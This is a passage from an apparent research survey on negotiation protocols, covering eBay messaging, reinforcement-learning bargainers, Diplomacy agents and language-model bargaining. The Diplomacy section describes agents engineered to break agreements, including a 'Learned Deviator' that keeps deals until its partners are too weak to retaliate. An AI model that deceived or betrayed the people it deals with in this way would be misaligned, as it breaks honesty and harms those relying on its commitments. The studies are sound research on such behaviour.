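3. Only about 6% of the website negotiations included a message. If the whole difference came from those, messages raised their success rate by about 7.7 points.

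Since 56% of all negotiations failed, a drop of 7.7 percentage points is a reduction in breakdown of about 14%. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 3 to 12 points. Across the whole website, the change added about four sales per thousand negotiations.

The first two steps assume that the two groups would have developed alike without the change, as they did in the six weeks before it. The third step also assumes that the new message box had no effect on people who left it empty. That seems plausible because so few people used it, but a seller might, for example, take an offer less seriously if it came without a message. The estimate applies to people who chose to send a message, and forcing everyone to write might help less.

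Some of the failures were probably efficient, because the buyer valued the item less than the seller did. Messages cannot usefully prevent those, so they may have reduced wasteful failures by more than 14%. Some pairs may also have used messages to arrange a sale outside eBay and avoid its fees, and these sales would appear in the data as failures.

People started using messages within days, but the effect took about four weeks to develop fully. Over that time, sellers who sent many messages began to write more alike, while buyers, who rarely wrote more than once, showed no such pattern. Experienced sellers tended to be polite and precise and to mention costs, such as eBay's commission of around 10%, while less experienced ones wrote more effusively and praised the product. A buyer may not know about the commission but can check it, so it is a more credible reason for refusing a price than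 "I can't go any lower".

Messages that resembled the ones sellers sent in the tenth week were also more likely to lead to a sale. When the researchers compared messages by the same seller, the association was weaker and no longer statistically significant. The association may mean that sellers learned to write better messages, or just that better sellers write differently.

### From people to software agents

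In the eBay and sealed-bid studies, conversation supplemented formal offers. eBay users could send friendly messages, but a sale still required someone to accept a price, and the people who talked before bidding still had to submit bids. Software agents can use the same arrangement. These studies are therefore a reason to allow free text alongside typed proposals, but they give little evidence about dropping typed proposals.

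Agents should also benefit from being able to try again when the proposer does not know what the other side wants. A buyer's agent whose proposal of a June handover is rejected can try August. In the supply contract, however, the manufacturer had enough information to calculate the most efficient price per unit. A program could do this before the first offer, so much of the improvement that people made through concessions would disappear. A retailer's agent that looks only at profit would also not favour an offer for being a concession.

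Whether an agent punishes low offers depends on its owner's instructions. An agent that maximises profit in each negotiation accepts the one-cent offer that people reject. Its owner could tell it to refuse anything below 30% of the surplus, but this improves the offers it gets only if the other side knows or learns about the instruction, and otherwise the agent loses sales.

The efficiency above the theoretical ceiling is the result least certain to carry over to agents, because it depends on people revealing things that a purely strategic bargainer would hide. An agent told to get the best price may misstate its limit every time, and other agents would then have no reason to believe it. Two honest agents could do as well as the people who met face to face, but each owner would be tempted to switch to a less honest one.

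## Agents trained by reinforcement learning to propose and accept

Before language models could bargain in plain English, researchers studied these questions with agents trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent starts by acting almost at random, receives a reward that depends on the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that earned more. Unlike the people in the previous experiments, an agent trained only in this way has no dislike of lying or unfair offers unless the designer builds one into the reward.

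### Proposals with a fixed meaning and symbols without one

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divide a pool of items of three types. Both agents see the pool, but each sees only its own values for the items. They take turns. On each turn, an agent either accepts the other's latest proposal, which ends the game, or makes a new one stating how many items of each type it would keep. It can also send a string of symbols that have no meaning at the start of training.

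The researchers opened and closed these two channels separately. When they closed the proposal channel, the agents still made proposals but could not see each other's, so an agent that accepted a proposal did so without knowing its terms. They usually randomized the length of each game, because a fixed limit lets the agent that proposes last make an ultimatum.

The reward for self-interested agents was the value of their own items, while the reward for prosocial agents was the total value of both agents' items.

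| Open channels | Self-interested: efficiency | Self-interested: turns | Prosocial: efficiency | Prosocial: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 87% | 3.6 | 93% | 3.1 |
| Symbols | 75% | 5.4 | 99% | 3.7 |
| Both | 87% | 3.4 | 92% | 3.0 |
| Neither | 77% | 3.0 | 95% | 2.3 |

Self-interested agents learned to bargain with proposals and divided the value about equally. In one game, the pool held five items of one type, five of another and one of a third. The first agent began by asking for four items of the third type, an impossible demand that a simple format check would have blocked. After both agents made some concessions, the last recorded proposal was worth 37 points to one agent and 35 to the other, out of a possible total of 77.

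These agents did not learn to use the symbols. They mostly repeated a single one, and they did no better with only symbols than with no channel. Cao and colleagues also trained a program to guess the agents' private values from their messages. It was right 21% of the time for one agent and 25% for the other, compared with 20% without the messages.

This fits the theory of cheap talk, in which messages carry less information as interests diverge. But the hidden proposals could also explain the result. If the other side has to accept blindly, a selfish agent does best to demand everything, whatever the two have told each other. The symbols made no difference in the version with both channels, which is closer to a real protocol with free text.

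Prosocial agents did develop a language. The agent that moved second described its values, and the first agent used them to work out the best division. The guessing program identified 81% of the second agent's values but only 26% of the first's. Efficiency reached 99% with messages alone but fell to 92% when the agents could also see proposals. Cao and colleagues suspect that the agents relied on the ready-made proposals during training and never fully developed the symbols.

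A designer shouldn't conclude from this that typed proposals interfere with talk, because language models have already learned what words mean. Later experiments in which language models bargain with and without free text can therefore test the value of talk separately from the ability to invent a language.

Being prosocial also puts an agent at a disadvantage when others are not. Cao and colleagues trained a selfish agent with ten partners, only one of them prosocial. The selfish agent, using proposals, got 81% of the maximum from the prosocial partner when it could not tell the partners apart, and 96% when it could.

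Agents may ignore a message channel because they don't need it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), agents playing simple games with fixed payoffs never learned to communicate, whatever the payoffs were. An agent could instead learn what the other usually did. When the payoffs changed at random every round, agents whose interests partly agreed began to send informative messages.

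### Deals about future moves

In Cao and colleagues' game, an acceptance divides the items immediately, so neither agent can break the deal. Many real deals, however, are promises about what the parties will do later. Researchers have studied such promises in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete to control a majority of the supply centres on a map of Europe.

Diplomacy players need each other because units of equal strength block each other. In an example from *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, by Bachrach and Kramár (2022), a red unit and a blue unit both try to enter Paris, and neither succeeds. The red unit gets in if another unit supports it, and that unit may belong to a different player. In the standard game, players talk before each turn and then reveal their moves simultaneously. The rules don't require them to keep their promises.

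Typed deals for Diplomacy are older than these trained negotiators. *Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019) describes a hand-written program for a 2017 competition. Players could promise a specific order for a unit or agree to keep out of a province, and the players involved accepted or rejected the deal. The software prevented players from breaking their promises. When another player asked for support, half of the program's probability of accepting depended on how much it needed the unit itself. *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* (de Jonge, Baarslag et al., 2019) discusses why successful negotiation programs for this game were so hard to write.

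In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. Each agent had one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate every player's chance of winning. The researchers then stopped the training and added negotiation procedures they had written themselves, so the agents did not learn to bargain.

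In this work, a deal is a restriction on what two players may do in the next turn. For example, Red may not move from Ruhr to Burgundy and must move from Piedmont to Marseilles, while Green must move from Brest to Gascony. A deal between players *i* and *j* is written as a pair (*Rᵢ*, *Rⱼ*), where *Rᵢ* is the set of moves that *i* may still make. A "move" here is a set of orders for all of a player's units.

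An agent that keeps the deal gives every forbidden move a probability of zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1. If *P*(*a*) is the probability of move *a* without a deal, its probability under the deal is

*P*(*a*) / Σ *P*(*b*), for *a* in *Rᵢ*,

where the sum covers every move *b* in *Rᵢ*. The agent can use the same formula to predict what its partner will do.

### Two ways to agree on a deal

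The Mutual Proposal protocol offers each pair of players only one possible contract, which in these experiments was peace for one turn. Neither player may then move into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre that the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The protocol works as follows:

1. Each player decides, for each of the other six, whether to propose peace.
2. If two players have both proposed it to each other, the peace takes effect for the next turn.
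3. If only one of them has proposed it, neither is restricted.

A player accepts a proposal by making a matching one, so there is no separate accept message. A player can make peace with several others at once. To decide whether to propose peace to another player, an agent simulates the next turn many times with and without it, and proposes if peace improves its own estimated chance of winning.

The Propose-Choose protocol allows much more detailed deals. A contract lists the exact orders for every unit on both sides:

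1. Each player may propose one contract to each of the other six.
2. Each player then looks at the contracts they have sent and received, up to twelve in total, and selects one. They can also indicate that they would accept either of the two contracts between them and the partner they have chosen.
3. If both partners select the same contract, it takes effect for the next turn. If each would accept either contract but they rank them differently, the system picks one at random.
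4. Players without a matching choice move freely.

In Propose-Choose, a proposal does not commit the proposer, who may select a different contract in the second step. In the house sale, the buyer's proposal becomes a deal as soon as the seller accepts. Players in Propose-Choose do not have to answer any particular proposal. Because each player can close only one deal per turn, a greedy proposal is likely to lose to a better one from another player.

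The agents find contracts that the other side might select by using the Nash bargaining solution, with each player's chance of winning as the payoff. What a player would get without the contract depends on possible deals with others. If a player could reach a 23% chance of winning with another partner, they have no reason to accept a contract that gives them 22%. The agents therefore simulate which deals the others might make and update their estimates several times before proposing a contract.

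### What agents gain by negotiating

Kramár and colleagues mixed one to six negotiators with silent agents, which could not communicate, and ran 10,000 games for each mix. All the agents used the same networks and the same method for choosing moves. Negotiators won up to 1.56 times as often as silent agents with Mutual Proposal and up to 2.49 times as often with Propose-Choose. In a game with six negotiators and one silent agent, a ratio of 2.49 would give each negotiator about a 16% chance of winning and the silent agent about 6%.

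The difference between the two protocols may come mostly from what the contracts contain, not from how the agents propose and accept them. A peace contract only bars two players from attacking each other, while a full list of orders lets them plan an attack together. Kramár and colleagues note that another type of contract might have made Mutual Proposal more effective.

The total prize in Diplomacy is fixed, so two players who cooperate take winning chances from the other five. In the house sale, by contrast, a deal creates a surplus. The Diplomacy results are therefore good evidence that typed deals help the players who make them, but they don't show whether such deals increase the total gain across all players.

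Agents can also learn to bargain. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to form teams and share the gains through binding agreements. Their method did not depend on a particular protocol. The agents beat hand-written bots, and their agreements were consistent with the fair divisions that game theory predicts.

### Agents that break their deals

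The negotiators in Kramár and colleagues' first experiments always kept their deals because their programs allowed nothing else. The researchers then added agents that could break deals, but kept the same contracts and the same steps for agreeing on them.

A Simple Deviator negotiates like the other agents, then chooses its move as if it had no deal, though that move may happen to respect the contract. A Conditional Deviator deliberately breaks the contract when doing so looks better for it. To decide, it assumes that its partner will keep the contract and compares its estimates of the best move the contract allows and the best move overall.

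Simple Deviators won significantly more often than agents that kept their deals, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. An agent benefits even from forgetting a deal, because the deal still restricts its partner's moves. For example, if two neighbours agree on peace and one sends its army to another front, the other can move into the empty province.

Every agent in these games knew exactly what the contract required, so no deviation resulted from a misunderstanding. In Propose-Choose, precision may even help the deviator, since the contract lists every order the partner is about to carry out.

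### Punishing broken deals

The researchers tried two defences. Binary Negotiators refuse all further deals with an agent that has broken a deal with them. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make the deviator lose. Normally an agent chooses the move with the highest estimated value of *Vᵢ*, its own chance of winning. After player *j* breaks a deal with it, a Sanctioning Agent maximises

*Vᵢ* − α*Vⱼ*

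for the rest of the game. With α set to 1, as in the experiments, the agent will give up one percentage point of its own chance to take two from the deviator.

Refusing further deals greatly reduced the deviators' advantage but did not always remove it, especially when there were few Binary Negotiators. Sanctions worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the agents they cheated. A Conditional Deviator breaks a contract for even a slight gain, often early in the game, and then has to keep playing while being punished.

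A more patient deviator might do better, so Kramár and colleagues built the Learned Deviator. It keeps its deals until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. After that, it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers ran more than 40,000 games for each of many combinations of the two thresholds, with one deviator against six Sanctioning Agents.

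| Best Learned Deviator | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in win rate over Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

With seven players, winning 1.7% more often raises the chance of winning only from about 14.3% to 14.5%. The agent waits until it is in a strong position before breaking an agreement, so its high win rate after a breach doesn't mean that the breach caused the win. It behaves like human players who keep their promises for most of the game and break one near the end, when there is little time for revenge.

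These results depend on the other six agents punishing broken deals. Agents do worse when they impose sanctions, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium. If the agents kept learning, some might stop punishing or start breaking deals. Bachrach and Kramár suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents, or tracking reputations, could help.

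The Learned Deviator was also fairly simple. It considered only two features of the game, and one that considered more might find better moments to break a deal.

### Clear agreements and enforced agreements

Clear agreements probably made sanctions easier, though they did not protect the agents that kept them. A Sanctioning Agent has to recognise a breach before it can respond. In Diplomacy all moves are public, so the agent only has to check whether its partner's move was in the permitted set. If the partner had written "I'll help you in the south if I can", the agent would have had to judge whether a missing attack broke the promise. The experiments did not include vague agreements, so they do not measure how much clarity matters.

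*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) compares two forms of enforcement in a game where three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player gives one of their own chips to another player or discards it. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, which tied winners share. Two players who swap chips can get 1/2 each, instead of the 1/3 from a three-way tie, but each would do better by accepting a chip and giving nothing back.

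Without contracts, the agents learned to discard all their chips. The researchers then let each agent offer a contract on every turn, naming a partner, what the partner should do and what the agent itself would do. If two agents' offers matched, the software forced both to carry them out. Two agents that could sign contracts learned to swap chips, and they consistently beat a third that could not. When all three could sign contracts, they competed for partners and discarded fewer chips.

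In a later version, the software no longer forced the agents to act. An agent had six time steps to keep its promise and otherwise lost 1 point, as much as the whole prize. At first, the agents still moved almost at random, so they kept breaking contracts and learned to stop signing them. The researchers had to push them into signing during training. The agents eventually learned to swap chips, but they gave fewer than under forced compliance. Hughes and colleagues think this is because some agents still broke their contracts, which gave the others a reason to hold back.

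The comparison is only suggestive, because the training settings, the time allowed and the pressure to sign also differed. It also lacked a version in which agents could sign a contract and break it without penalty.

Retaliation can replace binding acceptance only in some deals. A supplier that delivers every week could lose future orders if it broke an agreement, and the customer can see whether the goods arrived. The seller of a house may never meet the buyer again, so a threat to refuse the next deal would do little to stop the seller from backing out after accepting a $228,000 offer. The buyer therefore needs a court or a system that carries out the sale.

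### From typed contracts to conversation

Researchers at Meta moved Diplomacy agents from typed contracts to natural language. Their agent Cicero, described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), combines a language model with strategic reasoning so that it can discuss plans with people. Its promises are written in free text and are not binding.

An agent that plays well does not necessarily negotiate well. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports about two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed people, but its communication was weaker than its strategy. A comparison of their win rates reflects both abilities. Kramár and colleagues could separate the two because their negotiators and silent agents chose moves in the same way.

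## Joint decisions under a forced accept-or-reject rule

In most of the earlier examples, one side could gain at the other's expense, so a bad deal could result from greed, bluffing or poor reasoning. DialOp, a set of dialogue tasks by Lin and colleagues, removes this conflict by giving two or three agents the same score for a joint decision, so none of them has a reason to lie or hold out for a larger share. But each agent knows only part of the problem, so they have to combine what they know, under a rule that forces them to accept or reject a proposal.

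### The rules of DialOp

Every message in DialOp starts with one of four types: message, propose, accept or reject. The "message" type is for free text. A proposal can be partial or full. In the travel-planning task, a full proposal names three places to visit and a partial one names fewer. The sender can attach free text, such as a question, to a proposal.

An agent can answer a partial proposal in free text but can only accept or reject a full one. If all the other agents accept, the game ends and the proposal becomes the decision. A rejection clears the proposal and the conversation continues. An agent who likes two of the three places in an itinerary therefore has to reject the whole itinerary before explaining what is wrong with the third.

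Lin and colleagues define the agents' goal as the reward for the decision minus the cost of the conversation:

*R*(decision) − Σ *C*(message)

*R* is the shared reward and *C* is the time or effort a message takes. Suppose an assistant has to choose between a museum and a park, and the wrong choice lowers *R* by 10 points. If both are equally likely to be right, asking the user raises *R* by 5 points on average, so the assistant should ask unless *C* is more than 5 points. If the assistant is already 95% sure, asking adds only half a point, and proposing is probably better.

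*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had language models make this kind of comparison before asking a question. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four settings, including flight booking and medical diagnosis. Its largest advantage was 1.36 points of utility, when questions carried a high penalty.

### Three tasks

In Assignment, two conference organisers match eight reviewers to eight papers. A table of 64 scores shows how well each reviewer fits each paper, and each organiser has a 40% chance of seeing each score. On average, about 31 of the scores are visible to only one organiser and 23 to neither. The software also multiplies each organiser's scores by a different hidden factor, so reading out the numbers does not help much. Instead, the organisers have to make comparisons, such as saying that one reviewer is much better than another for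 a certain paper. Either organiser can propose a matching.

In Planning, an assistant helps a user choose three places to visit in a city, and only the assistant can make proposals. The assistant has a database of places, and the user has a list of preferences described as strong or mild.

In Mediation, an assistant books flights for two users who want to arrive at about the same time but can talk only to the assistant. The assistant does not see their calendars or know which meetings matter most. It can make a partial proposal to one user or a full proposal to both, and a full proposal succeeds only if both accept it. Here too, the users cannot propose.

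Lin and colleagues first collected 409 dialogues between people, which typically took about eight minutes. These are the averages:

| Task | Possible decisions | Messages | Proposals | Score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 40,320 | 18.4 | 1.7 | About 90% |
| Planning | 9,139 | 9.0 | 3.0 | About 90% |
| Mediation | 900 | 10.9 | 2.8 | Close to 100% |

The figure for Planning is the number of ways to pick three of 39 places, ignoring order, and the figure for Mediation is based on an assumed 30 flights per user. Assignment has by far the most possible decisions, yet people made the fewest proposals in it and did most of the searching by talking.

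### Why proposals alone search badly

There are eight possible reviewers for the first paper, seven for the second and so on, which makes 8! = 40,320 matchings. If one organiser could send only full proposals and the other could only accept or reject them, each answer would carry at most one bit of information, so it could at best halve the number of possibilities. Identifying one of the 40,320 matchings takes log₂(40,320) ≈ 15.3 bits, so the organisers would need at least 16 answers.

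In practice they would need far more. An acceptance ends the game, so until then the proposer receives only rejections. If the other organiser accepts only the best matching, each rejection rules out just one of thousands of matchings, and trying them in random order would take about 20,000 proposals on average. Even if the other organiser accepted anything in the best 1%, it would take about 100.

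A sensible proposer would do better by starting with matchings that look good on its own scores. In Assignment, the other organiser can also reject a proposal and make a different one. A full counterproposal reveals more than a yes or no because it specifies one of 40,320 matchings, but it does not show which pairings the organiser is sure about and which are guesses. The users in Planning and Mediation cannot make proposals, so without free text they could only say yes or no.

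Free text helps because people can discuss one part of the decision at a time. If the organisers agree on the reviewer for one paper, only 7! = 5,040 matchings remain. In one of the published dialogues, the organisers settled five of the eight papers this way. Neither had a good candidate for the other three, so six matchings remained, and they called choosing among the six a gamble. One organiser then made the dialogue's only proposal, and the other accepted it.

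Partial proposals can work as questions. In a published Planning dialogue, the user wanted live music and had a budget of $40. The assistant found a venue for $30, proposed it together with a cheap but distant restaurant, and asked whether the user would prefer a nearer one that was slightly over budget. The user chose the cheaper restaurant and asked for an outdoor attraction suitable for children. The assistant added a garden to the itinerary, and the user accepted. If the assistant had guessed a third place and made a full proposal, the user would probably have had to reject it before mentioning the children.

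Agents can also send preferences in a typed message. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents chose goals on a map. The agents exchanged rankings of the goals once. If they wanted the same goal, each then named the agent that should get it, without further discussion. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed on the first attempt in more than 90% of these conflicts. A ranking of eight goals can carry 15.3 bits, as much as a full matching, and software can read it without interpreting prose. But these agents all had the same description of the map, so they had less to tell each other than the organisers in Assignment.

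### Judging a plan that one could not describe

People can often tell whether they like a plan even if they could not have described it in advance. DialOp imitates this in its Planning task. Whenever the assistant proposes a full or partial itinerary, only the user sees its score and how much each place, the travel time and the budget contributed to it. The user might discover that a distant museum is worth the journey, or that most of the lost points come from travel.

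The user therefore learns something new about their own preferences from a scored proposal. If the proposal is full, though, the user must first accept or reject it and can explain a rejection only afterward.

Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, studied how much reacting to proposals helps. The task was to choose one of three start times for each of ten schools in San Francisco, which allows 59,049 schedules. Language models played 436 parents, principals and others with an interest in the result, each with its own preferences and a tool for checking how well a schedule met them. Another language model proposed schedules with the help of an optimisation program.

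After a single exchange, the second model found the best possible schedule for the simulated person in 16.7% of cases. That figure rose to 26.3% when the simulated people were told to share everything at the start, and to 65.1% with a full conversation. Some of this gain came from having more attempts, since the researchers counted the best schedule that came up at any point in the conversation. But the result still suggests that asking people to list all their wishes in advance is a poor substitute for showing them a plan.

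Drossman and colleagues also varied what the checking tool revealed. For half the simulated people, it showed only whether a schedule was the best possible. For the others, it also showed which of their wishes the schedule met. Among those who expressed themselves vaguely, the success rate was 44.0% with the simple tool and 69.7% with the detailed one. Among those who gave precise targets, the rates were 70.6% and 76.1%.

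All of them could reply in free text, so this comparison does not measure the effect of a forced response. But it is a reason to show the receiver of a proposal a breakdown like the one in DialOp, especially if the receiver is not used to expressing preferences in numbers.

### GPT-3 as an assistant

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, as the assistant in 77 games with thirteen people. These dialogues were longer than those between two people, but the scores were lower. When GPT-3 played every role, the dialogues were longer still and the scores even lower. The researchers suspect that human partners made up for some of the model's mistakes, for example by volunteering information.

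GPT-3 made several kinds of mistakes that the message types did not prevent. It invented flights, ignored requests and asked general questions such as "Do you have any other preferences?" It sometimes described one plan in free text and then proposed another. In Mediation, it sometimes made a proposal after asking only one of the two users what they wanted.

It also tended to get stuck making similar proposals. The researchers told participants to accept the best proposal they could get when this happened, so an acceptance in these games does not always mean that the user was satisfied. Without this instruction, many dialogues would probably have been even longer.

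GPT-3's developers had not trained it to score highly in long dialogues. Training models by having them play such dialogue games against each other might help, but according to *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play* (2024), earlier agents trained this way gradually drifted away from language that people could understand, even when they had started from human text.

### Forcing a final proposal

GPT-3 could have scored badly because it asked the wrong questions or because it chose badly from the answers. To test this, Lin and colleagues gave it the first half or first three quarters of a dialogue between two people and let it finish the game by itself. In a third version, GPT-3 got the whole dialogue except the final proposal, which it had to make immediately. The people had already exchanged the information they considered important, so GPT-3 only had to choose well from it.

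In Planning, GPT-3 scored better when it saw more of the human dialogue, but its final proposals were still much worse than the human participants'. In Mediation, it did much better than random choice, but seeing more of the dialogue did not help. In Assignment, Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3 did no better than random choice.

Better questions alone would therefore not have been enough for GPT-3 in Assignment. A standard algorithm can find the best matching almost instantly from a table of scores. But GPT-3 first had to turn remarks such as "above average" into comparable values, so the test does not distinguish misunderstanding the dialogue from failing at the calculation. It also does not measure how well GPT-3 would have asked questions if another program had made the final choice.

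DialOp cannot show whether requiring the receiver to accept or reject a full proposal helped or hurt. People and GPT-3 played under the same rules in every version, and those rules always included this requirement. Testing its effect would require a version in which the receiver could, for example, answer a full proposal in free text.

The rule would probably have little effect on people in Assignment. They made 1.7 proposals per dialogue, and a completed game ends with an accepted proposal, so on average they rejected fewer than one full proposal per dialogue. After a rejection they could go back to talking. The rule might matter more for a model that keeps making full proposals, because its partner has to reject each one before saying anything else.

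### Newer models on similar tasks

The public code for DialOp, *The DialOp Environments* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023), comes with GPT-3 as the assistant and lists no scores for newer models, but researchers have since tested them on tasks with much the same structure.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, call DialOp the closest earlier work to their own. Their agents also share one reward and each see part of the problem. An agent either accepts the current proposal or declines it and writes a message to the others. In the simplest task, two agents choose dishes for two guests using a limited stock of ingredients. GPT-5.1 reached 96% of the maximum reward on this task. In a harder task, three agents divide ten jobs. All three can make proposals, but only the leader can end the discussion.

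The researchers ran the harder task in two further versions. In one, a single agent received all the information and decided alone. In the other, all three agents received all the information and still discussed the decision. These are the average rewards, as percentages of the maximum:

| Model | Split information, discussion | All information, one agent | All information, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
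| GPT-5.1 | 80 | 92 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53 | 80 | 88 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60 | 59 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50 | 41 | 55 |

The last column shows how well the agents choose when they don't have to share information, a test much like the forced final proposal in DialOp. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 55% even then, so choosing was its main problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more because the information was split. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have lowered all of these scores.

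Discussion helped every model that already had all the information. In one game, a lone agent worked out that a worker would need seven hours for three jobs and had only six, then assigned all three anyway. In the three-agent version, the other agents refused proposals that exceeded the limits they could see. Letting agents reject proposals can therefore catch mistakes even when they all want the same thing.

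Lin and colleagues had hoped that tools would help models make the final choice. Wang and colleagues gave their agents an optimisation program, which improved results for some models but not others. With split information, the last plan the program gave GPT-5.1 would have earned 97% of the maximum on average. GPT-5.1 never adopted that plan unchanged, and it earned 76%. A designer could have the program submit the proposal itself, but the program relies on the model's summary of what the other agents know, so this would work only if the model had understood them correctly.

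With more recent models, gathering information can be a bigger problem than choosing. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which an operator knows facts that are missing from the records. The model can question the operator before it submits a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the model can revise it up to twice. The best possible plan has a loss of 0, and a plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1.

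| Model | Loss when told all facts | Loss of first plan after asking | Loss of last plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, but when it had to ask for them, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. The models were also bad at working out which facts to ask for. In one task, for example, the best plan depends on when the first vehicle has to be back but not on when the second does. Across all tasks, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that didn't.

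Rejections partly made up for this. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after its plans were rejected. Rejections helped less on larger problems. GPT-6.1 Sol's loss fell from 0.18 to 0.01 in the easiest tasks, but only from 0.88 to 0.82 in a group of 17 larger tasks.

GPT-6.1 Sol probably got these results because two rejections did not reveal enough of what it was missing, as expected from the calculation for the 40,320 matchings. Tang and colleagues suggest that feedback does little when a problem is too hard for the model, but that does not explain the results here, because GPT-6.1 Sol's loss in the larger tasks was only 0.07 when it had all the facts.

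The operator in these tests was a language model built to imitate people, based on 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator. When these people responded to a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to correct it. An ordinary simulated user, not adjusted to imitate them, left it out 7% of the time. Researchers who test proposal protocols with ordinary simulated users may therefore overestimate how much an agent can learn from a person's rejection.

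## Language models bargaining with and without free text

The organisers in DialOp needed free text to share what they knew. Agents that bargain for themselves can also use it to persuade or mislead, but they may not need it, because each offer already reveals something about the side that makes it. A direct test is to have the same language models bargain twice, once with messages and once with only offers and answers. Liang and Xu made the cleanest comparison of this kind in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, their study of simulated supply contracts.

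### A supply contract with private demand

A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over a contract that states a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (80 units on average) or low (40 units), and the seller considers both equally likely. They alternate offers for up to ten rounds and earn nothing if they never agree. Both know each other's discount factor, which is 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 per round.

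The best quantity is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. Allowing for random variation in demand, the total gain is then about $2,161 in the first case and $961 in the second. A buyer with high demand may therefore want to pretend that demand is low, so that the seller asks for less.

Whether a buyer with high demand gains by pretending to have low demand depends on how patient both sides are. Suppose the buyer goes first and both discount factors are 0.9. By Rubinstein's formula, the seller accepts 47% of the gain, so an honest buyer with high demand offers $3,423 for 80 units and earns $1,137. A buyer who pretends offers $1,655 for 40 units, resells them for $2,400 and earns only $745. The seller can therefore believe that a buyer who orders 40 units has low demand.

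If the buyer's factor is 0.4 instead, the seller can hold out for 84% of the gain. The buyer then earns $338 by being honest and $389 by pretending to have low demand. A buyer whose demand really is low can still prove it by ordering about 38 units instead of 40, which costs that buyer very little but removes the profit from pretending.

In equilibrium, if the buyer goes first, the two sides reach a deal in round one. If the seller goes first, a buyer with high demand accepts immediately, and a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. Averaging these cases gives the benchmark of 1.25 rounds. Liang and Xu took the seller-first case from a 2015 model by Feng, Lai and Lu, and derived the buyer-first case themselves.

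Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargain against a copy of itself, with and without free text. None of the models is among today's strongest. In the version with text, an agent's reply contained a typed action, the numbers, a message to the other side and private reasoning. In the version without text, the agents exchanged only numeric offers and decisions to accept or reject. Everything else was the same. Each version had 2,160 negotiations, 15 for each model in each of 16 combinations of demand, first proposer and patience.

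Both versions used typed messages and required the receiver to respond before making its own proposal. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding free text to such a protocol, but it does not test the protocol itself, since neither version used free text alone.

### Fewer deals, mostly because of two models

| Models | Agreement: text | Agreement: offers only | Efficiency: text | Efficiency: offers only | Rounds: text | Rounds: offers only |
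|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 98.9% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 92.8% | 2.98 | 3.15 |
| Flagship | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 3.25 | 3.23 |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 92.5% | 2.93 | 3.39 |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 87.7% | 2.75 | 2.81 |

The models did slightly better with text on all three measures, and the overall differences are statistically significant. Without text, the share of failed negotiations rose from 1.1% to 3.6%. A failure counts as zero efficiency, so dividing efficiency by the agreement rate gives the average efficiency of completed deals. This was about 96% both with and without text, so the extra failures account for nearly all of the efficiency lost without text.

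The changes also differed greatly between models. Without free text, efficiency fell from 84.6% to 74.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 96.1% to 85.7% for Qwen3-32B. Most of the models created about as much value with or without it, and the average drop among the other seven was only about 0.4 percentage points. GPT-5-mini's average number of rounds rose from 2.43 to 3.63, which accounts for roughly four fifths of the overall increase.

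Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Rationalis?* that removing language made bargaining slightly faster. They used the house sale from Heddaya and colleagues' study, ran 100 negotiations for each of four small OpenAI models, each bargaining against itself, and reused that study's data on people. With only numbers, the models needed 0.2 to 0.6 fewer turns than with language, and people needed 0.5 fewer. The two studies found effects in opposite directions, but apart from GPT-5-mini the effects are small.

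### Why the models take so long

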